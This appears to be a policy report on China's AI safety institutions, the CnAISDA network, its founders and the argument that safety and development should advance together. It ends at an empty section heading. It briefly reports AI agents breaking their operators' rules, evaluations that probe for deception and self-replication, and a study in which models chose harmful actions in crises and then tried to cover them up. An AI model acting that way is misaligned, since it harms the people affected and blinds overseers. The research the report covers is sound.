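# China's AI safety research institutions and their positions on safety and development

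## AI safety institutes and how Chinese AI policy is made

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI), researches its risks and helps set standards for it. Britain and the United States announced the first two in autumn 2023. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025 as a network of existing universities, state laboratories and think tanks. These institutions have published a good deal about how to weigh safety against development and where to set limits on AI, but none of them can issue China's AI rules. A handful of Party and state offices do that, so readers of Chinese statements on AI need to know who is speaking and, often, what one Chinese word means.

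### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the systems that run on them. In November 2023, the governments of 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

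The same governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Catastrophic risk" has since come to mean a risk of very large harm that is hard to reverse, such as someone using a model to help make a dangerous pathogen, or people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) distinguishes these risks from privacy violations, biased systems and harmful images, which some institutes put first, and judges the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing. By autumn 2026, routine government documents also covered loss of control. American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules without being instructed to, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response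 Practices*.

A safety evaluation is a test of what harm a model can do or help with, and of how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests:

- help with misuse, such as cybercrime or weapons acquisition
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of the safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them
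- signs of possible loss of control, such as a capacity to deceive operators or to replicate without help

The British government argued that it should test AI models, even though developers test their own, because outsiders could not verify the companies' results and some national-security tests need knowledge only a state holds. It also acknowledged that testers may underestimate a model, and said the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a release decision.

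### From Bletchley to a dozen different designs

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce set up in April 2023. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary. Her department published the institute's functions on 2 November, during the summit at Bletchley Park. The United States timed the announcement of its own institute to the same summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and promised cooperation with the British institute. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the summit. Elmgren and Guest note in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that some American officials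 reportedly opposed inviting China.

Japan founded an AI safety institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped it with the British and American ones because all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity was evaluation, which supported their research, their work on standards, and their cooperation with companies and foreign counterparts. Testing depends on access to companies' models. In May 2026 the American body had agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before public release, alongside older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A standing criticism of such institutes is that they may find it hard to be impartial about companies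 they rely on for access.

Later institutes did not follow this pattern. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. The European Union's AI Office regulates the market as well as evaluating models. Canada, France and India each spread the task over several existing organisations, as did China. A network is quicker to set up and spares a government from choosing one of several rival institutions, but it does not by itself create a new team of testers. The focus also shifted. Singer and colleagues found that when France and India announced their bodies in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control.

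The first two institutes, in Britain and the United States, have also changed. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, so doubts about an institute's independence from its government are not limited to China. Comparisons between China's network and a Western safety institute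 should specify the institute and the year.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers mostly use "safety" for freedom from accidents and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, so an English translator usually has to choose one even when the Chinese author did not specify which.

"Safety" is sometimes clearly the better translation of *anquan*. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published excerpts from a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan* as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019). But the white paper's history of the subject begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, science fiction rules meant to stop robots from hurting people, a problem that involves no attacker or threat to a state.

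In other contexts, 安全 can only be translated as "security", as in the name of the Ministry of State Security (国家安全部), an intelligence service. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that its minister, Chen Yixin, wants a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. An English reader who sees this described as a call for "AI safety" will picture something rather different from what an intelligence chief likely has in mind.

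The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the title of one draft national standard uses it twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title as "Cybersecurity Technology" followed by *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Neither English word suggests the standard's main concern, which, according to CSET's summary, is keeping models from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of its monopoly on power.

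This has led to disagreement about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, citing the final version of the standard above. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 signatories helped draft the standard.

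The project's researcher also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Two named no programmes and praised government policy instead. The third named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

This is a convincing reading of the standard, but the inference from the standard to the pledge is weaker. The overlap in drafters shows that many signatories knew the official usage of *anquan*, but not that they meant the same thing each time they used the word. A company can test for both forbidden political content and help with chemical weapons. Readers can reliably tell which meaning is intended from the list of harms that follows the word.

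### The offices that write the rules

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, maps the bureaucracy. He warns that parts of the map are informed speculation because outsiders can see little of the internal politics, but the outline is clear enough. Party commissions give political direction and approval, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues the large development plans, and the ministries and two agencies of similar rank write nearly all the regulations.

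The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI. It wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and developers must file their models with it before launch. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it close access to China's top leaders. For most of the past five years, its concern was "content security", meaning that AI should not upset the state's control of online information. Sheehan finds that over roughly the last two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have added psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents to their concerns.

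The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, which it co-signs. Its research institutes test and certify products. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is also a member of CnAISDA. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark (a common set of tests) for large models, with data leaks and false answers among its targets.

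After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this role, and it is unclear from outside how well it works, but the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. It also runs the national plan to spread AI through the economy, so it has obvious reasons to consider the economic cost of safety rules.

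Much of the detail that engineers work from comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. Its generative AI standard shows how a draft becomes a national standard. TC260 released a draft in October 2023, when its English name was still the National *Information Security* Standardization Technical Committee, though CSET's translators titled the document "Basic *Safety* Requirements". A later version added a supply-chain security check on the hardware the models use. A draft national standard followed under the names of the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, and the final text took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers personal data and copyright in much more detail. CSET doubted that officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts on companies competing so fiercely and releasing models so quickly.

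TC260 has also paid more attention to the dangers that safety institutes abroad study. In 2025, it and CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination body, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks that focuses significantly on extreme ones such as loss of human control. The catalogue now guides new standards, many of them from a recently founded working group on AI *anquan*.

Other ministries are sometimes involved. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where AI is heading, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads on diplomacy.

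### How professors reach the ministries

University experts have no vote on AI policy, but they have access to policymakers. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior Party leaders. The Party also influences universities, whose presidents are generally Party officials and whose research priorities stay in line with national ones.

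Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council from outside. He also chaired an expert committee of the science ministry that published nonbinding ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The binding rules of 2021 and 2022 dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Still, principles from the ministry's expert committees later influenced the language of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic document. Experts also help with drafting. Two scientists who had written with Singer and Sheehan on international AI safety, for example, contributed to the generative AI standard.

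So their influence shows first in the vocabulary and topics of policy discussions. It does not necessarily change what companies are required to do. According to Sheehan, the people best placed to talk to foreigners often have little power in China, while those with power have little experience of such talks or little interest in them.

### Whose position is it?

The Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao was speaking for himself when he told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". A CAICT report that June called AI a "sword of Damocles", which was the institution's view. The phrase carries added weight because CAICT is under a ministry, but it is not the ministry's policy.

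A position counts as the government's only if a regulation, an official statement or a leadership decision supports it. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this was the first time the government had used the phrase about AI. Even official texts differ in force. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding some AI technologies to its export-control list. The list was a draft open for comment, but a duty to register such exports applied immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

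State media cause the most confusion because one newspaper publishes views from several sources. An editorial gives the paper's own opinion, within what the Party will tolerate or wants heard, and binds no ministry. China Daily's report on Chen Yixin conveys a minister's view. A signed article gives its author's view. In September 2026, for example, the translator David Cowhig posted an essay on law and AI by a professor, Zou Zugeng, from the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, under the title *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026). The Party's ideological journal *Qiushi* had reprinted the essay, which is a mark of approval, but the argument remains Zou's.

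Confusing these sources can misrepresent Chinese policy. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee set the goal of an oversight system for AI *anquan* without specifying the risks. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing in *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. Attributing his words to the Central Committee would credit the leadership with a concern about frontier AI that it had not yet put in writing.

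## The Chinese institutions and the authority they speak with

The July 2024 decision encouraged people who wanted China to found a safety institute, though it did not commit the country to one. A month earlier, several Chinese panellists had welcomed the idea at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. They were replying to remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might set up an institute. Eight months of rumours and rival bids followed.

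### Rival bids, then a launch in Paris

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which he directs, opened in September. A Shanghai group with a similar name had started in July, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Zeng also spoke at the United Nations that September, where he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented the network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website under the same Chinese name was online by then, but it did not identify anyone behind it.

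Foreigners looking for a Chinese counterpart had to guess which body to approach. In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended five bodies whose work overlapped most with that of the British and American institutes. All but the standards committee TC260 later joined the official network, directly or through a parent university.

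In November 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. China was also not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason, and left open whether the organisers also preferred "like-minded" partners. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose writer attended side events in Paris, described a Chinese worry that the network would settle how to test AI models without China, in effect writing rules for everyone.

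CnAISDA first appeared on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the event, introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. A report by Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), says the members acted "under the support of the Chinese government".

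No official publicly confirmed government support for CnAISDA until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, the economic planning agency, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the institutions had founded the network "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference calls this the first such confirmation. "Support" can mean many things, and Huo did not say which ministry, if any, supervises the network. Singer and colleagues had speculated a month earlier that the NDRC was the sponsor, and Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but does not confirm it.

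So CnAISDA has permission to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, which is less than authority to commit China to anything.

### What the eight founders contribute

Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are three of the bodies most involved in its activities. The Institute for AI International Governance studies policy and organises conferences. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds unofficial talks with American think tanks. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences does the computer science, including work on safety tests.

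Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025, it published a risk framework with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, along with a test of 18 leading models for dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update to the Carnegie paper by the same authors, describes this as a significant step but rates Chinese testing as far less mature than British or American work. The laboratory used the British institute's testing software, Inspect.

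However, in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the China analyst Paul Triolo points out that the laboratory might be asked to judge its competitors even though it develops frontier models, runs commercial operations and depends on state support. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release.

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has better connections to companies. It leads an industry alliance and has run a safety benchmark since 2024. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The first results of the year covered only AI agents that run on users' devices, and CAICT's test plans for the first half of the year left out much of what it had added. CAICT invites companies to register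 for these assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

BAAI's main contribution is bringing people together. Its conferences have included safety sessions with foreign scientists, and it has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the foreign organisations it names. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage people from talking with BAAI, although it does not forbid conversations.

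Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-organised the Paris launch and does technical research. Its researchers contributed to a March 2025 paper that tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, many of the models chose a harmful action without malicious instructions and then tried to cover it up.

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences employs Zeng Yi, its best-known contributor, who works on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. Peking University's role is less clear, since its scholars attended the launch but neither DigiChina nor Concordia AI attributes a specific task to it.

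The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) is the network's oddest member because it has had little to do with AI safety. Like CAICT, it sits under the industry ministry. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and part of it works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might provide office support, as it does for industry associations, or might be there to speak for development among so many safety specialists. The second explanation would fit the network's name, but there is no direct evidence for either.

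### The leading figures

Andrew Yao gives the network its scientific prestige. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its AI college, and leads Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so he has a say in two of the network's eight founders. In 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about extreme risks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, reports five meetings up to April 2026, when the group met in London.

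Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, is the policy specialist. He is dean of both the Institute for AI International Governance and Schwarzman Scholars, a Tsinghua master's programme that takes about 80 percent of its students from abroad. He and Yao both co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Xue also led the drafting of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions, that describes AI safety as a global public good.

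Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads CISS. She announced the CnAISDA network in Paris and in a newspaper article, and AI Frontiers calls her the network's main public spokesperson, though CnAISDA's website did not mention her when the Carnegie researchers looked in June 2025. She has long experience of this sort of diplomacy. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report on AI in China and the United States, counts 14 dialogues on AI and international security between CISS and the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Fu's former rank helps her get a hearing, but she no longer speaks for the foreign ministry.

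Zeng Yi has gone furthest in warning about human extinction. He raised it in a 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, and that year he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He served on the UN's advisory body on AI and sits on a national committee on AI governance. The official network ended up with the name on his 2024 slide, although his institute is not one of its founders.

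### Beijing-AISI and Concordia AI

Beijing-AISI acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which has the status of a province. It appears to test Chinese models, and its researchers have developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to catastrophic risks. In spring 2026 it also published a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. Its English name closely resembles those of national institutes, so a foreign reader could easily mistake its findings for those of CnAISDA or the central government. Its only formal overlap with CnAISDA is Zeng, whom CnAISDA's website lists among its leading figures.

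Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise. It is not a state body. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, names Brian Tse as Concordia AI's founder and chief executive. Concordia AI publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China and an annual survey of the field. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and launched the second version in July 2026. Ng helped write the first *International AI Safety Report*, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* again lists her as a contributor.

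Much of what English readers know about Chinese AI safety comes through Concordia AI. It is unusually well informed, partly because it takes part in the events it reports on. It wrote the 2025 risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tse signed that year's IDAIS statement. Its facts can be treated as reliable, but its stake in the field's success could bias its judgments of how much progress China has made.

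### Does CnAISDA do the work of a safety institute?

CnAISDA clearly cooperates with foreign counterparts. It also does the evaluation, research and standards work of a safety institute if everything its members do counts as the network's work.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams, budget or programme for testing models. They compared this with the British institute, which started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Four months later AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff, no budget and no Chinese-language website. It concluded that the Party's 2024 call for an oversight system had so far produced "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

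The network has become more active since its launch. At the World AI Conference in July 2025 it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included government officials, Yao, and foreign scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CnAISDA also released a revised set of voluntary company commitments at the session.

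A year later, on 18 July 2026, it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated safety evaluation, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. The agenda was more technical than in Paris, where several speakers talked about the uses and future of AI in general.

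Still, the workshop report announces no joint test or agreement with a foreign institute, and it mentions no secretariat or budget. The topics for open discussion included the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that the participants themselves did not consider the matter settled.

The members do evaluation and research under their own names. The standards committee TC260 is outside the network, but some of the same people lead its work. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety with Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. CnAISDA's website lists both men among its leaders. A foreign institute that meets them through CnAISDA is therefore meeting people who help draft Chinese national standards, although they don't draft them on CnAISDA's behalf.

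Triolo argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. In his account, China has a distributed system in which Shanghai builds the machinery for testing models, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for and how the results should feed into governance. This describes the people and projects fairly, but it is less convincing as a description of a system, because someone has to decide which models to test, get access to them and act on a bad result. Triolo himself says that China still lacks a trusted national capability for independent evaluation. Until one exists, a foreign institute that wants to run a joint test will have to arrange it with Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT.

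### The Paris initiative

At the launch CnAISDA circulated an *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. Singer and colleagues reprint it in both languages. It makes six proposals:

1. a global governance framework with the UN at its centre and an active role for safety institutes
2. joint action against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime
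3. scientific consensus on severe risks and red lines, with early warning of catastrophic dangers
4. more open sharing of information about standards, regulation and research
5. international cooperation on technical safeguards, with research networks and expert panels
6. help from leading AI countries for developing countries that want to govern AI safely

The first proposal is more ambitious than its title suggests. It calls for the international community to keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Taken literally, this would require a way to find such models and the power to stop them. The proposals do not specify who would have that power. They set no deadlines and do not oblige the eight founders to do anything in particular. They are best read as an agenda for discussion from a group of institutions, although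 their emphasis on the UN matches the Chinese government's preference.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly in the third proposal. The English has "early warning *thresholds*", which implies a measurable point that triggers a warning, while the Chinese has only "early warning" (预警).

### Safety first or development first

The network's English name is the China AI *Safety and Development* Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI *Development and Safety* Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may stress safety for foreigners while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. The web address, cnaisi.cn, fits this reading because it combines "CN" with "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute.

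The founders had not settled on an English name at the launch, which may explain at least some of this. Tsinghua's report of the launch uses "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph, and Fu Ying's article called the body a "Network". A planned message for foreigners would presumably have been more consistent. By July 2026 Tsinghua was using the English name with "Safety" first throughout, so the founders eventually chose that order, but the early inconsistency makes it risky to read a strategy into the choice.

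"Association" also misleads English readers about the structure. An association usually has members, officers and an office, but the Chinese word 网络 means "network", which better describes what exists.

### Why China set it up

The network's founders describe it as a channel to foreign safety institutes, and most of what it has done fits that description. It launched abroad, its website was in English, and its events bring foreign guests together with Chinese experts. But it is far from the only channel. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025. In May 2026, the Chinese and American leaders agreed to start one too. Governments can make commitments in those talks. CnAISDA is more useful for technical conversations that diplomats are not equipped to have, or for maintaining contact when official relations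 are bad.

Singer and colleagues call the launch of CnAISDA a significant victory for experts who worry about catastrophe. Yao, Xue and Zeng were warning about extreme risks well before 2025, and the Paris initiative mentions existential risks. But I-AIIG, BAAI and the others already had access to officials, so it is hard to tell what the network added. The clearest gain is a public platform with government backing. At the 2025 plenary, for example, a planning official and the head of CAICT discussed AI safety in front of a large audience.

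A more sceptical interpretation is that the state wanted to take part in global discussions without binding itself. CnAISDA costs little and imposes no tests on Chinese companies, and Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mainly to join those discussions. Geopolitechs, which called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat, allows for a less calculated explanation: the government may not have decided what it wanted, or Chinese institutions may have been unable to agree on who should lead.

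These interpretations are compatible, because the experts and the state can want the same organisation for different reasons. The sceptical interpretation best explains why CnAISDA has so few resources, and the experts' concerns explain why catastrophic risk features so heavily in its documents. A government budget for the network and the right to test models before release would be strong evidence against the sceptical interpretation, but there was no public sign of either by July 2026.

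Geopolitechs, one of the sceptics, forecast in its September 2025 article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that a new world AI organisation, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed that July, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation now exists as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Xi Jinping presented it as a milestone in his speech to the World AI Conference.

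CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing, and Tsinghua's report still described it as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes. WAICO had therefore not displaced CnAISDA by then, and it is poorly suited to doing so. It concentrates on helping developing countries with AI, and no major Western democracy has signed up, so a Chinese scientist cannot use it to compare test methods with the British institute. Geopolitechs was more accurate about political priorities, since WAICO received a head of state's endorsement and a headquarters in Shanghai, while CnAISDA, which had run a plenary the year before, met behind closed doors in the evening.

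## The argument that safety and development must advance together

The two nouns in CnAISDA's name belong to a standard formula of Chinese AI policy, which gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. Hardly anyone would object to the formula, partly because it can express at least three different claims:

- Compatibility: AI can become more capable and safer at the same time.
- Mutual dependence: neither lasts without the other, because unsafe AI eventually holds back development and a country without advanced AI cannot protect itself.
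- No sacrifice: nobody may give up one for the sake of the other.

The claim that safety and development are compatible is easy to accept, since the same is true of cars and medicines. The claim that each depends on the other is a prediction, so evidence can count against it. The claim that neither should be sacrificed for the other matters only when the two conflict, and it does not help resolve the conflict. For example, a developer whose new model has failed a safety test can release it or hold it back, and the claim gives no reason to prefer either.

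### How the formula entered the AI rules

The pairing of security and development predates the debate about frontier AI. In April 2016 Xi Jinping told a meeting on cybersecurity that security was the precondition for development, that development guaranteed security, and that the two should advance in step. Chinese leaders have also said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems.

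In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The stricter draft of April 2023 did not include this commitment, which entered the final text together with concessions to developers. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. The final text also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

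The idea that safety and development deserve equal weight has since become the usual summary of China's approach. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, describes the aim in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025) as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against unchecked development. But in November 2025 Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said China would continue to prioritise AI development in its plan for 2026–30, as Li reported in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (2025).

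### What four leading figures have said

Xue Lan said in July 2024 that safety and development are compatible. Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, reported his view that AI should bring the greatest possible benefit with the least possible risk, and that China had built a fairly complete system of rules for this. AI can bring the greatest benefit with the least risk only if more benefit never means more risk, and he did not discuss what to do if it does.

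In a *Science* article that May, Xue and Andrew Yao had joined Western researchers in urging companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wrote that governments should be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems that show worrying abilities until adequate protections are ready. This position goes further than all three claims because it holds that safety should take priority over development in an extreme case.

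Zeng Yi, the most outspoken of the four about the risk of extinction, departs even further from the argument that safety and development must advance together. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Fu Ying has been more concerned with relations between countries. In Paris, just before CnAISDA's launch, she said that AI science was advancing while relations between China and the United States were getting worse, and that this was damaging efforts to manage the risks. She treated international cooperation there as a condition of safety, but didn't say what a developer should do when safety lags.

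The formula is therefore something these four can all work under. It is not a full account of what they believe.

### The argument and its weak points

Chinese statements rarely spell out why safety and development should advance together. A fair reconstruction has three premises:

1. Failing to develop AI is itself a danger.
2. People will not trust or adopt unsafe AI.
3. Safety research needs advanced models.

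The conclusion is that capability and safety should grow together.

In 2024, Xue made a good argument that failing to develop is dangerous. The world is behind schedule on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and he cited an analysis in which AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets and harm a small number. The figure of 134 matches a 2020 study in *Nature Communications* by Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues, which found that AI might also hinder 59 of the targets, so "a small number" understates the possible harm. But Xue is still right that people can suffer when they go without useful technology.

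One objection is that this argument supports using AI, but not necessarily building ever more powerful models. A clinic, for example, can benefit from a model that already exists. China's industrial policy also depends heavily on adoption. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reports that the State Council wants the adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Most of that adoption would not require a new frontier model every few months.

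Chinese officials can reply that a country without its own frontier models depends on rivals who may cut it off. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and proposed stronger domestic technology as part of the answer to AI's risks. American restrictions on chip sales to China make this a serious reply. However, it only justifies keeping up with rivals, which a country can do at a lower speed if they slow down too.

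Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) supports the premise about trust, arguing that an imbalance between capability and safety damages public trust and adoption. Yet people often adopt technology before it is safe. When discussing the cybersecurity risks that now worry Beijing, Chan (2026) mentions the many Chinese users who downloaded the AI agent OpenClaw in *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion article. Users are also poor judges of catastrophic risks. They notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer, but they have no reason to find out whether it would help someone else make a pathogen.

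A defender of this argument can point out that one disaster might turn the public against AI as a whole. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison is apt, but airline passengers rely on regulators who can inspect aircraft and ground them. If aviation is the model, the argument from public trust supports outside inspection and an occasional compulsory stop, which is more than most Chinese statements on AI ask for.

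The claim that safety research needs advanced models is the easiest to defend. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its testers if the model isn't capable of deception, and methods that work on older models may fail on newer ones. But existing models already have safety problems that researchers haven't solved, and researchers can study a powerful model in a laboratory without its developer selling it to the public. The claim therefore supports building some advanced models and giving safety researchers access to them, but it doesn't show that the next one should be built soon.

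Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a country should not neglect safety or development. It does not follow that the two should grow at the same rate, or that capability should keep growing when safety has fallen behind.

### The AI-45° Law

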